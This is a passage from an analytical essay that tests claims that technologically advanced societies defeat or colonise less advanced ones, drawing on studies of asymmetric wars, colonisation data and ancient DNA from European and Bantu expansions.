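Arreguín-Toft measured opponents' strength by size, whereas Hawking and Tyson were talking about technology. In his book, he treats technology as something that multiplies or divides a side's power, but he does not include it in the measure.

This affects many of the results. Britain and France defeated China in the Second Opium War of 1856–60, but the list records a failure for the strong side because China had far more people. Japan's defeat of China in 1895 and Israel's victory in the Six-Day War of 1967 are recorded the same way. In all three wars, the side with better weapons or a better-trained army beat a larger opponent, roughly as Tyson's rule would predict. Ethiopia's defeat of Italy in 1896 also counts as a win for the weak, but Ethiopia was the less industrially advanced side.

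The 28.5 per cent therefore includes both wars the weaker side won against better technology and wars it won because its own technology was better. To separate them, someone would have to code each side's equipment at the start of each war, as we could for cavalry in China using the Song horse trade.

### Matching and opposing strategies

Arreguín-Toft explains the results by how each side fights. A side using a direct approach tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while a side using an indirect approach tries to break the enemy's will. Guerrillas do the latter by wearing soldiers down while avoiding battle, and strong states do it by attacking civilians, which he calls barbarism. If both sides use the same approach, the strong side keeps its advantage and should win quickly. If they use different ones, the war drags on until the strong side's public or its rulers lose patience.

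The strong side won 76 per cent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, while the weak side won 63 per cent of those in which they used different approaches. Wars with different approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for the others. Arreguín-Toft thinks wars with different approaches became more common after 1945 because the great powers prepared for tank battles in Europe, while rebels elsewhere copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla campaigns in China.

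Strategy seems to matter, but it can explain only a small part of the decline. The strong side won 76 per cent of wars when the two sides' approaches matched and 37 per cent when they differed, a gap of 39 points. Wars with differing approaches rose from 5.9 per cent of the total in 1800–49 to 22.2 per cent in 1950–98, or by about 16 points. That change alone would lower the strong side's overall win rate by about 6 points (0.16 × 39). The actual fall was also 39 points, so most of it must have another cause. Even in wars where the approaches matched, the strong side has done worse since 1950, winning 18 of the 30 on the list.

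The 63 per cent also comes from only 22 wars, of which the weak side won 14, and some of the coding is odd. Arreguín-Toft writes that he coded the American war in Vietnam as one of opposing approaches, but it appears in his list of cases as one of matching approaches. So do the French wars in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. Recoding all four as opposing would help his argument, since the weak side would then have won 18 of 26.

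### What each side has at stake

Andrew Mack gave the older explanation in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). As Arreguín-Toft summarises it, the strong side cares less about winning because, unlike the weak side, it would survive a defeat. When the fighting goes badly or takes too long, voters in a democracy, or rival members of the elite in a dictatorship, force the government to stop. On Mack's account, the greater the gap in power, the less the strong side has at stake, which partly offsets its advantage.

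Arreguín-Toft raises three objections:

- Strong states often persuade themselves that a small war is vital. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in southern Africa in 1899 because it thought the sea route to India, and with it the empire, depended on the Cape.
- Impatience takes time to build up, and Mack's theory does not explain why some of these wars end quickly while others last for years.
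- If a given gap in power always produced the same gap in motivation, the strong side's win rate should have stayed level for two centuries.

The third objection is the most damaging, although Mack's argument could be modified to meet it. The stakes for the weak side may have risen as nationalism spread, and the stakes for the strong side may have fallen once colonies stopped looking essential. In that case the gap in motivation grew while the gap in power stayed the same. But then motivation no longer follows from relative power, and that link made the theory useful for prediction.

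### Mechanised armies and insurgents

Lyall and Wilson (2009) come closer to testing the effect of technology in *Rage Against the Machines*. They compiled data on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 in which rebels used guerrilla warfare, at least 1,000 people died in battle and each side suffered at least 100 casualties. They counted a win for the government only if it destroyed the rebel organisation or ended the war without making political concessions. The great powers won about 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. The win rate for other states fell from 80 to 33 per cent.

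Lyall and Wilson blame changes in armies. A nineteenth-century army bought or seized most of its food from the people around it, and so learned who lived where, who hated whom and who might help. A modern army brings its fuel, spare parts and meals from outside and lives on large bases. It has fewer soldiers on foot and hears less from the population, so it struggles to tell rebels from bystanders. When it punishes the wrong people, it drives them to join the rebels. In Vietnam, American officials generally rated hamlets that marines guarded on foot as more loyal than hamlets under the army's mechanised units.

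To test this, they counted soldiers per armoured vehicle in each government's army before the war. The least mechanised quarter had more than 833 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanised quarter had 108 or fewer. Since 1918, moving from the least to the most mechanised quarter was associated with a 50 per cent fall in the expected chance of victory, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 89 per cent. For the period since 1945, the interval reaches 116 per cent, although a probability cannot fall by more than 100 per cent. The estimates are therefore better evidence that mechanisation reduces the chance of victory than of the size of the reduction.

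Even the direction of the effect is open to doubt, because rebels usually choose guerrilla warfare when they expect to lose an open battle. If tanks deter people from fighting in the open, or beat them quickly when they do, a list of guerrilla wars leaves out those successes. *Rage and the Machines* (Mehrl 2023) found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed between 1989 and 2016. This counts somewhat against the theory that mechanised armies hit the wrong people, though an army can alienate civilians without killing them.

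Later research on Iraq suggests that equipment matters less than what commanders do with it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* describes two studies that used the rotation of American and British units to compare light and heavy forces. The researchers argue that a force's structure should be judged together with how it operates.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle had made a similar argument about conventional battle in *Military Power* (2004). He thinks European armies had learned by 1918 to survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, and coordinating infantry with artillery. An army that fights this way loses far fewer people to advanced weapons than one that stands in the open. He concludes that a technology gap is decisive mainly when the less advanced side also lacks these skills, so equipment alone predicts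 the winner poorly.

### What the colonial wars add

MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, looks for the origins of later failures against rebels in colonial rule. He rejects explanations based on how governments build and train their armies or on how deadly or determined the rebels are.

Colonial wars differ from later interventions in ways that can't be measured by counting vehicles or soldiers. A colonial government often had local tax collectors, chiefs and troops on its side before a revolt began, as the East India Company did in India. It also expected to stay, so people who helped it had less reason to fear being abandoned to their enemies. An American officer in Vietnam could not promise local allies that American forces would stay and protect them. If this is right, high win rates before 1914 partly reflect political control that Europeans had already established,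 and they overstate what an outside power could do on arrival.

Lyall and Wilson's results partly fit this. A state's material power was associated with victory before 1918 but not afterwards. Foreign occupiers did worse than other governments only in the later period, when their expected chance of winning was 59 per cent lower. Outside support for rebels hurt governments in both periods. Since 1918, a government's expected chance of victory has been 87 per cent lower when rebels had both foreign aid and a refuge across a border.

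### What counts as losing

The figures since 1950 depend heavily on the definition of defeat, as the American war in Vietnam shows. The United States wanted a viable, independent and non-communist South Vietnam but withdrew in 1973 without securing one, so it failed in its main aim. Yet Arreguín-Toft judges that American forces had defeated the North militarily by 1969. If defeat means being conquered, the United States was never at risk of it, because North Vietnam could not invade.

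Applying the last definition to the whole list changes the result considerably. The list gives outcomes for 44 wars that began in 1950 or later, and the strong side failed to win 23 of them (52 per cent). In nine of those 23, a colonial or foreign power gave up and left without being conquered: France in Tunisia, Morocco and Algeria; Britain in Cyprus; Portugal in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique; the United States in Vietnam; and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. If we don't count these withdrawals as defeats, the strong side's failures drop to 14 of 44 (32 per cent), and several of those were stalemates.

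Domination means lasting control, so a strong side that withdraws has failed to dominate. By that standard, some of the strong side's victories should not count as successes either. The list records a British win over the Mau Mau rebels in Kenya in 1956, but Kenya became independent in 1963. According to the publisher's summary of Arreguín-Toft's book, the United States won its war in Afghanistan within a few months in 2002, but the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021.

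Neither definition measures harm. The Vietnam War killed more than a million Vietnamese, and the winning side suffered far more than the United States did.

### Ability or restraint

Strong states may have won less often after 1950 because they were less willing to do what winning required, rather than less able to win. The evidence for this is strongest in Vietnam, where American leaders limited the war because they feared that China would intervene and start a third world war. By 1967 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had concluded that North Vietnam might have a breaking point, but that reaching it would mean something close to genocide. Earlier empires had accepted fewer limits. Russia defeated the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus in 1859 after felling much of Chechnya's forest to deny them cover, and as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in British concentration camps in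 southern Africa.

But restraint can't explain the whole decline. The Soviet Union and Portugal were dictatorships when they fought in Afghanistan and in Africa, and neither won. Lyall and Wilson found no link between democracy and defeat over the full two centuries, though democracies did somewhat worse after 1945. Governments outside the great powers also became less likely to win, and many of them were fighting for their own survival, with little reason to hold back. Brutality did not reliably work. French soldiers used torture to win the Battle of Algiers in 1957, but the torture turned French opinion against the war and stiffened Algerian resistance, and France gave up the country within five years.

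Nuclear weapons made strong states more able to destroy a society, but no more able to govern it. A conqueror who wants taxes, labour or a friendly government needs living people who will cooperate. After 1950 the inhabitants could often get rifles, money and shelter from a rival great power, which few opponents of European empires could do a century earlier. A strong state that wanted only the land, and not its inhabitants' cooperation, would have faced fewer of these difficulties.

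## Which countries were colonised, and how many independent cases there are

A list of countries can include those that submitted without a fight and those that nobody attacked, which a list of wars would miss. Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman (2016) used a list of countries in *Who was colonized and when?* to study which non-European countries came under West European rule, and when. They found that European powers were less likely to colonise places with a long history of farming and government, or with more advanced technology in 1500, and tended to colonise them later when they did.

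### How the study classified countries

The three economists' 2012 working paper, *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization*, describes their data, which cover 111 countries with about 95 per cent of the world's population outside Europe. A country counts as colonised if Belgium, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal or Spain ruled most of its territory at some time between 1462 and 1945. Rule through local princes counts, but a sphere of influence does not. By this definition, Europeans colonised 92 of the 111 countries.

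A country's date of colonisation is the first year colonial rule was effective over at least a fifth of its present territory. This gives 1521 for Mexico, 1765 for India, 1820 for Australia and 1936 for Ethiopia. Chile's date is 1540, although the Mapuche kept most of their land until the nineteenth century.

The other 19 countries escaped West European rule, which is the outcome the study explains, but not all of them stayed independent. Russia ruled seven: Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. Japan ruled Korea and Taiwan, the Qing dynasty ruled Mongolia, and settlers from the United States governed Liberia. That leaves Afghanistan, China, Iran, Japan, Nepal, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and several of these lost ports, territory or control of their foreign policy.

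Some classifications are debatable. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay note that neither this study nor an earlier one by Ola Olsson treats China as colonised, but they describe China's colonisation as "later and lighter" than India's. A yes-or-no classification also hides differences among colonised countries. The political scientist Jacob Hariri, whom the economist Chris Blattman quotes on his blog, argues that some early states were strong enough to resist colonisation, while others had enough administration for the colonisers to rule through it. The study puts the second group in the same category as countries where Europeans replaced the government entirely.

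### How the technology index works

The measure of technology comes from *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, in which Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) scored the technology in use within the borders of today's countries. For 1500, they looked at five sectors:

- Military: eight yes-or-no items, including a standing army, cavalry, muskets and heavy naval guns.
- Transport: six items, including the wheel, the magnetic compass and ships that had crossed particular oceans.
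- Communications: four items, namely paper, books and two kinds of printing.
- Industry: two items, iron and steel.
- Agriculture: a four-step scale that runs from hunting and gathering through herding and hand cultivation to the plough.

They averaged the items within each sector and then averaged the five sectors, so the overall score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a society had three of the eight military items, two of the six in transport, two of the four in communications, both metals and the plough. Its sector scores would be 0.375, 0.333, 0.5, 1 and 1, and its overall score would be about 0.64. A society that farmed by hand and had nothing else on the list would score 0.13.

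In 1500, Europe averaged 0.86, Asia 0.66, Africa 0.32, the Americas 0.14 and Oceania 0.12. The large Asian civilisations were close to Europe, with China scoring 0.88 and Western Europe 0.94.

The index mostly avoids the circular reasoning of calling a side advanced because it won, since the scores for other continents describe their technology before Europeans colonised them. The choice of items still involves some hindsight, because half the transport items concern ships that reached distant oceans, and Comin and colleagues chose the list knowing who had later used such ships to build empires. They report that merging the ocean-going items into one made no significant difference.

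The weights are also arbitrary. Industry has only two items, so iron alone adds 0.1 to a country's score, while cavalry adds 0.025. This ratio is strange, given that Mongol horsemen conquered China. The score leaves out irrigation, roads and medicine.

Where several peoples lived within the borders of a modern country, Comin and colleagues used the most advanced one, so the Aztecs represent all of Mexico. Large countries may therefore score higher simply because they contained more peoples to choose from. The researchers sometimes inferred one technology from another, such as muskets from heavily armed warships. They recorded a technology as absent only if they had direct evidence of its absence, but they acknowledge that more advanced societies were more likely to leave records.

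### The size of the effects

Ertan and his co-authors used two kinds of regression, which estimates how one factor is related to an outcome when the other factors are held equal. The outcome was whether Europeans colonised a country in the first kind, and when they did so in the second. The factors included the technology index, an index of how long the territory had been governed by its own people above the level of a tribe, and the number of years since its people began to live mainly by farming. They also measured the sea distance from a port at the north-western tip of France (by routes that predate the Suez and Panama canals), any further distance overland, latitude, and how well the climate suited malaria mosquitoes.

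The next table converts the working paper's coefficients into more familiar units. The dates refer to a country that Europeans would otherwise have colonised in 1700. Each of the first three rows comes from an equation with only one measure of early development, and the last three come from the equation with the technology index.

| Difference between two countries | Odds of colonisation | Date of colonisation |
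|---|---|---|
| 0.1 more on the technology index | 20% lower | 22 years later |
| 0.1 more on the statehood index | 19% lower | 12 years later |
| 1,000 more years of farming | 30% lower | 18 years later |
| 1,000 nautical miles farther by sea | 26% lower | 9 years later |
| 10 degrees farther from the equator | 74% lower | 30 years later |
| 8 more points on the malaria index | No clear effect | 78 years later |

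The first row means that if a country with the average American score of 0.14 had a 90 per cent chance of being colonised, raising its score to the Asian average of 0.66 would cut that chance to about 74 per cent and delay colonisation by about 120 years. Technology therefore had a moderate effect on whether Europeans colonised a country and a larger effect on when.

The evidence is also firmer for technology's effect on the date of colonisation than for its effect on the odds. The effect on the date is highly significant, while the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on the odds just includes zero. The malaria result fits the history of tropical Africa, where disease delayed European colonisation for centuries but did not prevent it. Every 100 nautical miles overland reduced the odds of colonisation by more than a third, which helps to explain why Europeans did not colonise places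 like Afghanistan and Mongolia.

The three measures of early development overlap, because places that took up farming early usually had states and metal tools early too. When the economists put all three into one equation, only the length of farming history clearly predicted whether Europeans colonised a country, and only technology clearly predicted when. But the measures overlap too much for a regression on about a hundred countries to separate them reliably, so these results don't show that a long farming history prevented colonisation while technology only delayed it.

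Geography and disease are better predictors than early development of whether Europeans colonised a country. On a scale from 0 to 1, geography and disease alone give a fit of 0.51, and adding all three development measures raises this only to 0.56. For the date of colonisation, the figures are 0.34 and 0.47.

In the published article, Ertan and colleagues confirm the main pattern using other indicators of development and disease, and statistical methods meant to rule out some alternative explanations. They also say that the effects of distance, disease and latitude vary more with the sample of countries than the effects of early development do.

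### Countries that do not fit

The model does badly on Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria. People there have farmed for longer than almost anywhere else, so the development measures predict that these countries would not have been colonised. Britain and France took them between 1917 and 1920, when the Ottoman Empire lost the First World War, which the equations don't account for. Without these five countries, the fit of the full equation for whether Europeans colonised a country rises from 0.56 to 0.64, and the fit of the development measures alone rises from 0.25 to 0.45.

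The equation errs in the other direction for Liberia, which lies near the equator, about 3,000 nautical miles from France. For that location, the equation gives a more than 98 per cent chance of European colonisation, even assuming Africa's highest technology score and the world's worst malaria. The study counts Liberia as never colonised because the settlers who took control in the nineteenth century were Black Americans. They and their descendants governed the indigenous majority until 1980, so Liberia is not a good example of a weaker society being left alone.

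With rough values for Thailand's position and technology, the equations give it an 80 to 90 per cent chance of being colonised. It kept its king and government, partly because it lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and each power preferred a buffer to a border with the other. To keep its independence, Thailand gave up territory and accepted unequal treaties. The equations leave out rivalry between colonisers, which did more to preserve Thai independence than anything Thailand had in 1500.

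*Land productivity and colonization* (2022), a later study of 136 present-day countries between 1462 and 1922, suggests that the models also left out land productivity. West Europeans were more likely to colonise naturally productive land, and they kept it for longer. Once the study took land productivity into account, several factors from earlier research no longer had a significant effect. It suggests that productive land was attractive because colonists needed to feed themselves from the start and because Europe, short of food and raw materials, wanted to import them.

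This result weakens the case for the earlier factors but does not rule them out. Good land and early farming often go together, so adding one to an equation can hide the effect of the other. The study shifts attention from the capability claim to the conduct claim, because fertile soil makes a country more attractive to a conqueror but not obviously easier to conquer.

### What the comparison can establish

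Outside Europe, countries with less advanced technology tended to be colonised earlier and, less certainly, were more likely to be colonised at all. This supports a moderate version of the capability claim. We can't use it to estimate how often the more advanced side dominates in general, because the colonisers were always the same few West European states, which were at least as advanced as nearly everyone they met. The data contain no voyages in which the newcomers were clearly less advanced.

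The index also measures technology in 1500, which may be long before contact led to conquest. Kenya's colonisation, for example, is dated to 1888, so its score describes the tools people there had almost four centuries earlier and leaves out the industrial weapons the British had acquired since. The study is therefore a better test of whether an early lead lasts than of how a technology gap at the moment of contact affects the outcome.

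The equations also cannot distinguish countries that Europeans were unable to colonise from those they chose not to colonise. Britain defeated Nepal in a war from 1814 to 1816, took about a third of its territory and left the rest independent. Nepal counts as uncolonised in the data, just as it would if it had won the war.

Modern borders are also a problem, because Europeans drew many of them. Hispaniola counts twice, as the Dominican Republic (dated 1505) and Haiti (dated 1550). Several hundred Aboriginal peoples count once, as Australia. The Mexica and the Tlaxcalans share one entry, although Spain treated them very differently. If the colonisers had divided Africa into half as many territories, the study would have had fewer cases, even though the same things would have happened to the same people.

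In the working paper, Ertan and colleagues also looked at incomes today. Countries that Europeans colonised early tend to be richer now than those they colonised late, apparently because more Europeans settled in them and their institutions are better. But Ertan and colleagues warn that the benefits may have gone mainly to the descendants of colonisers and other settlers. Australia's present income is very weak evidence of how contact turned out for the people who lived there in 1788, so it does not rebut the harm claim.

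### Twenty conquests that count as two

The study's colonisation dates show how closely its cases are connected. Twenty present-day countries in the Americas came under Spanish rule between 1505 and 1600, and 33 in Africa came under European rule between 1881 and 1912. Of the 19 countries that the study counts as never colonised, 18 are in Asia or the Caucasus, and the other is Liberia. Much of the apparent relationship between technology and colonisation is therefore a difference between continents. Among the 62 colonised countries of Africa and Asia, each of the three development measures was still significant when tested separately, but together they explained only 7 per cent of the variation in dates.

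Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian statistician Francis Galton. In the 1880s Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Galton objected that some of those societies might have copied their customs from one another or inherited them from a common source, so Tylor might have counted the same case several times. The same problem arises if we count the Spanish conquests as separate cases. According to Diamond, Pizarro copied Cortés. The conquerors also came from one kingdom, carried the same diseases and weapons, and used each conquest to pay for and supply the next.

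A formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If n cases are all equally correlated with one another, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information about the average outcome is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two cases. When ρ is 0, the outcome of one case doesn't help predict the outcome of another, and when ρ is 1, all the cases turn out the same way, so together they count as only one. The average of correlated cases varies more from sample to sample than the average of independent ones. Its variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the formula divides n by that factor.

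Twenty cases with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent cases. Adding more cases of the same kind barely helps, since a hundred would count as 1.98 and no number would reach two. With a correlation of 0.1, the twenty would count as about seven. Nobody has measured the correlation for colonial conquests, and we can't estimate it from twenty identical outcomes, because independent cases could also have all turned out the same way if conquest was always likely to succeed. We have to judge it from what we know about the causes the cases shared.

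We can turn such a count into a prediction with Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. After s successes in n independent trials, the rule puts the probability of success in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). If the more advanced side won all twenty contacts and each was independent, its chance of winning the next one would be 21/22, or about 95 per cent. If the twenty contacts count as only two independent cases, its chance would be 3/4, or 75 per cent.

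The rule assumes that the probability of success is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent once that probability is fixed. It also assumes that, before seeing any evidence, we think every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, which is equivalent to having already seen one success and one failure. This starting point matters much more when there are few cases. Someone who began with the equivalent of three successes and three failures would reach 88 per cent after twenty successes, not far from Laplace's answer, but only 63 per cent after two.

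The claim being tested is that the more advanced side wins more than half the time. On Laplace's assumptions, two wins in two cases make it 87.5 per cent likely that the true rate is above one half, and twenty in twenty make it almost certain. So the famous conquests are still some evidence that the more advanced side usually wins, but they are very poor evidence that it always does, even though they all went the same way.

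Correlation between cases is a smaller problem when comparing countries within the European expansion, because causes that affected every country equally, such as better ships, cannot explain why Europeans colonised Peru three centuries before Egypt. But neighbouring countries had similar technology and often met the same conqueror at the same time, so these comparisons still provide fewer than 111 independent cases.

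### Contacts that left few records

The known cases may also be unrepresentative, because a conquest produces chronicles, lawsuits, tax lists and monuments, while a meeting that ends in a little trade may leave almost no record. Suppose that 40 out of 100 contacts end in conquest, and that records survive for 90 per cent of the conquests and 20 per cent of the rest. Historians would then know of 36 conquests and 12 other contacts, and would conclude that three-quarters of contacts end in conquest, rather than 40 per cent.

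Sailors from Makassar, on the island of Sulawesi, for example, came to northern Australia every year to collect sea cucumbers, which they sold to China. The visits began in the eighteenth century, or perhaps earlier, and continued until 1907. The sailors had metal tools and seagoing boats that the local Aboriginal people lacked. They traded, sometimes fought, and went home when the winds changed. Their visits are far less well known than the British landing at Sydney, and neither Hawking nor Tyson mentioned them.

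But terrible outcomes can go unrecorded too. Many of the Brazilian societies that died out after colonisation began probably disappeared before anyone wrote down how they had met outsiders. Because of these gaps in the record, we may overestimate how often contact led to conquest and underestimate how often it destroyed the weaker society. We can't correct both errors without knowing how many contacts of each kind are missing.

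The country study avoids part of this problem because it includes countries whether or not anything dramatic happened to them. But it leaves out countries with fewer than half a million people, which excludes most small island states. It also has no separate entries for peoples, such as the Moriori, who were destroyed or absorbed into a larger country.

### Conquerors from outside Western Europe

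Defenders of Hawking's generalisation can reply that conquest began long before 1492. Ertan and colleagues mention the Assyrian, Persian, Hellenistic, Roman, Mongol, Ottoman and Mughal empires, as well as the land empires of Russia and China. If largely unrelated expansions show the same pattern, European history alone can't explain it.

A hundred cases spread across several unrelated expansions provide more independent evidence than a hundred from one. If the correlation between cases in the same expansion is 0.5, twenty cases from one expansion count as about 1.9 independent cases, so five unrelated expansions of that size give about 9.5. A hundred cases from a single expansion count as fewer than two. Someone who wants to test the rule will therefore learn more from one well-documented Asian or African expansion than from another fifty European colonies.

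Such a search will also find cases where the less advanced side won, such as the Mongol and Manchu conquests of China. Suppose, for illustration, that the more advanced side won eight of ten independent cases. Laplace's rule gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning the next one, the same as if it had won two out of two. But the probability that its true rate of success is above one half is about 97 per cent with eight wins in ten, compared with 87.5 per cent with two in two. A longer, varied record that includes some defeats can therefore be better evidence that the more advanced side usually wins than a short unbroken run of victories.

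Some non-European conquests were not independent of European expansion. Russia conquered Central Asia with the same kinds of industrial weapons that Britain and France used in Africa, and the Māori invaders of the Chatham Islands relied on European muskets and a European ship. The expansions least connected to Europe's are mostly much older, and many of them happened among people who left no written records.

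## Evidence from ancient DNA and languages

DNA from ancient bones provides some of that missing evidence. Geneticists have recovered it from thousands of people who lived before writing reached their region, and can use it to estimate how much of a later population's ancestry came from newcomers. Language maps and databases of past societies add rougher evidence.

### How ancient DNA measures a migration

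Laboratory teams drill powder from teeth or from the dense bone around the inner ear, extract whatever DNA is left, and read up to about a million positions at which people commonly differ. Populations that have long lived apart have different frequencies of the variants at these positions. If two of them mix, their descendants' frequencies fall somewhere in between:

share from newcomers = (p_descendants − p_locals) / (p_newcomers − p_locals)

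If the frequency p of one variant is 80 per cent among the newcomers, 20 per cent among the locals and 65 per cent among the descendants, the newcomers' share of the descendants' ancestry is (65 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 75 per cent. Frequencies drift by chance, so researchers combine hundreds of thousands of variants. A few dozen skeletons can be enough, because each person inherits DNA from a great many ancestors. Men inherit a Y chromosome from their fathers, and everyone inherits mitochondrial DNA from their mothers, so researchers can trace male and female lines separately.

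But different histories can produce the same share of ancestry. Suppose newcomers start as 10 per cent of a population and have more surviving children, so that their numbers grow by 25 per cent relative to the locals' in each generation. After twenty generations, or about 500 years, they supply 91 per cent of the ancestry without killing anyone. If birth rates are equal but one parent in ten in every generation comes from abroad, the newcomers' share after twenty generations is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰). A massacre or an epidemic could have the same effect within a year. To tell these histories apart, researchers need other evidence, such as wounds on skeletons, DNA from germs, and signs of how many people lived in the area.

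Ancestry is also a poor measure of domination. The British governed most of India but left little DNA there, and farmers could replace foragers over many centuries without ever governing them.

### Farmers and foragers in Europe

Between about 6500 and 4000 BC, descendants of farmers from western Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, spread across Europe and mixed with the local hunter-gatherers. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* (Olalde, Altena and colleagues, 2026) reports that their ancestry replaced 70 to 100 per cent of the local ancestry. The farmers had crops and livestock that the foragers lacked, so they were ahead in producing food, though not obviously in weapons.

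The farmers' numbers alone could explain much of the replacement. If 1,900 farmers move into a district with 100 foragers and everyone intermarries, the foragers contribute only 5 per cent of later ancestry, even if none of them dies early. In much of Europe the foragers' share later rose, as farming communities absorbed more of them.

Olalde and his team studied 112 people who lived around the lower Rhine and Meuse, in today's Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany, between 8500 and 1700 BC. Forager ancestry there remained at about 50 per cent for some three thousand years longer than in most of Europe. The inhabitants of these wetlands kept hunting and fishing and only partly took up farming, probably because the early farmers' methods did not suit the land.

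The farming ancestry came mainly through women. All 43 men from the earlier farming period whom the team could classify had Y chromosomes typical of foragers, while 50 of 71 mitochondrial lineages came from farmers. The team thinks forager communities took in farming women, who may have brought knowledge of farming. We cannot tell from DNA whether those women came willingly. But in this region the less advanced communities lasted for millennia and adopted what they wanted from their neighbours.

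### Steppe ancestry and the replacement in Britain

Around 3000 BC, herders of the Yamnaya culture began moving into Europe from the grasslands north of the Black Sea. Their descendants mixed with farmers and spread across northern and central Europe with a style of pottery and burial called Corded Ware. The wetlands were again an exception. Three people from settlements there that used Corded Ware pottery had between zero and 16 per cent of their ancestry from the Corded Ware population. But after 2500 BC, people who made bell-shaped drinking pots, called beakers, appeared in the region, and about 82 to 87 per cent of their ancestry came from outside it.

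The change in Britain was even larger. In *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, Armit and Reich (2021) described the genetic evidence. None of the 51 people tested from before beakers arrived had steppe ancestry, while all 37 people buried with beaker objects and all 67 from the following centuries had large amounts. An estimated 93 per cent of the local ancestry was replaced.

Earlier researchers could not tell whether the remaining ancestry came from British farmers or from farmers whom the migrants had mixed with on the way. Olalde and colleagues could, because farmers near the Rhine had a distinctively large share of forager ancestry. In their model, this mixture accounted for all the farming ancestry of 28 people buried with beakers in Britain, with no contribution from British farmers. By the Early Bronze Age, locals had contributed at most 8 per cent of the population's ancestry, and possibly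 none. Four people, including a man buried with unusual wealth near Stonehenge, did not fit the model and may have had local ancestors or come from elsewhere in Europe.

This weakens one of Armit and Reich's arguments that some of the original population survived for a time, which was that the farming ancestry of many beaker users was a sign of early mixing with locals. Vuković, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2026), in *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers*, studied 30 people in south-west England and were similarly cautious, because migrants could have acquired such ancestry on the mainland. They also found newcomers in burial mounds that an unrelated population had built more than a thousand years earlier, so reuse of a monument is not good evidence that its builders' descendants were still there.

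What happened to the locals is still unclear. Armit and Reich found no mass graves or rise in injuries that would point to a violent invasion. This is weak evidence of peace, though, because people in Britain at the time mostly cremated their dead or disposed of them in ways that left little trace, so archaeologists might not have found the victims of a massacre. The population may already have been small, since cereal growing declined sharply around 3350 BC, fell again around 2850 BC and did not recover until about 2450 BC. New diseases may also have contributed.

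Armit and Reich proposed two explanations. Either migrants brought the beaker culture with them in a fairly rapid colonisation after 2450 BC, or people with steppe ancestry had been gradually moving into Britain for longer and the pottery spread separately. One woman from Vuković's sample, who died between about 2620 and 2470 BC, could be an early migrant. She was buried with a beaker, which fits the colonisation account. But she may have died long before the burial, in which case steppe ancestry may have reached Britain before the pottery did.

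Outcomes differed elsewhere. Most beaker users in Iberia had little steppe ancestry, and populations with and without it lived side by side for several centuries. Newcomers eventually supplied only about 40 per cent of overall ancestry there, but their male lineages replaced nearly all the local ones. This could reflect conquest, or a society in which newcomers' sons inherited the land and could support more children. In Orkney, off northern Scotland, however, *Ancient DNA at the edge of the world* found that most ancestry came from immigrants but local male lineages persisted. Local men probably had children with incoming women over many generations.

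### Were the steppe herders more advanced?

The herders' technology should be assessed independently of the outcome, because inferring that it was better from how numerous their descendants became is the same circular reasoning as before. They had wagons, herds and some metal tools, but no writing or cities. Farmers in the Balkans had smelted copper more than a thousand years earlier, and farmers in what is now Ukraine had built settlements that housed thousands of people. Central European farmers also had wheeled vehicles before the herders arrived.

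Cavalry probably does not explain the expansion either. The ancestors of modern domestic horses spread widely only from about 2200 BC, after steppe ancestry had reached Britain, so these herders did not fight as the Mongols did 3,500 years later. Their advantage may have been a mobile way of life based on milk and meat, or they may have moved into land that a shrinking farming population no longer used.

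It is clearer which side was ahead in Britain, where Beaker users brought copper and gold to people who had no metal. But many of the newcomers were farmers by then, as the British were, and a small number of copper knives could hardly have caused the population replacement that followed. The locals were organised enough to gather people and animals from long distances to build and use their monuments. Work on Silbury Hill, an enormous artificial mound, began at about the time the first beakers appeared. Britain therefore saw near-total replacement with only a modest technology gap. Central Europe shouldn't count for or against the rule until someone can show which side was ahead there.

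### The Bantu expansion

The expansion of Bantu-speaking farmers in Africa fits the rule better. It began 4,000 to 5,000 years ago near today's border between Cameroon and Nigeria and reached eastern and then southern Africa within the last 3,000 years. Later migrants also used iron. Most of the people the farmers met were foragers, though some in the east and south kept livestock.

In principle, Bantu languages could have spread without many people moving. *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa* (Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues, 2023) tested this with DNA from 1,526 living Bantu speakers in 147 populations. Genetic diversity fell with distance from western Africa, as it would if small groups had repeatedly split off and moved on, which indicates that people moved along with the languages.

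In some regions little local ancestry is left. *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique inform about the origins and dispersals* estimated Bantu-related ancestry at 99 per cent in its Angolan sample and 97 per cent in its Mozambican sample. The Tsonga and Chopi of southern Mozambique get 3 to 4 per cent of their ancestry from people related to the Khoe and San of southern Africa, through mixing about 1,300 years ago. Foragers usually live at low densities, so their share of ancestry could be this small even if farmers absorbed many of them.

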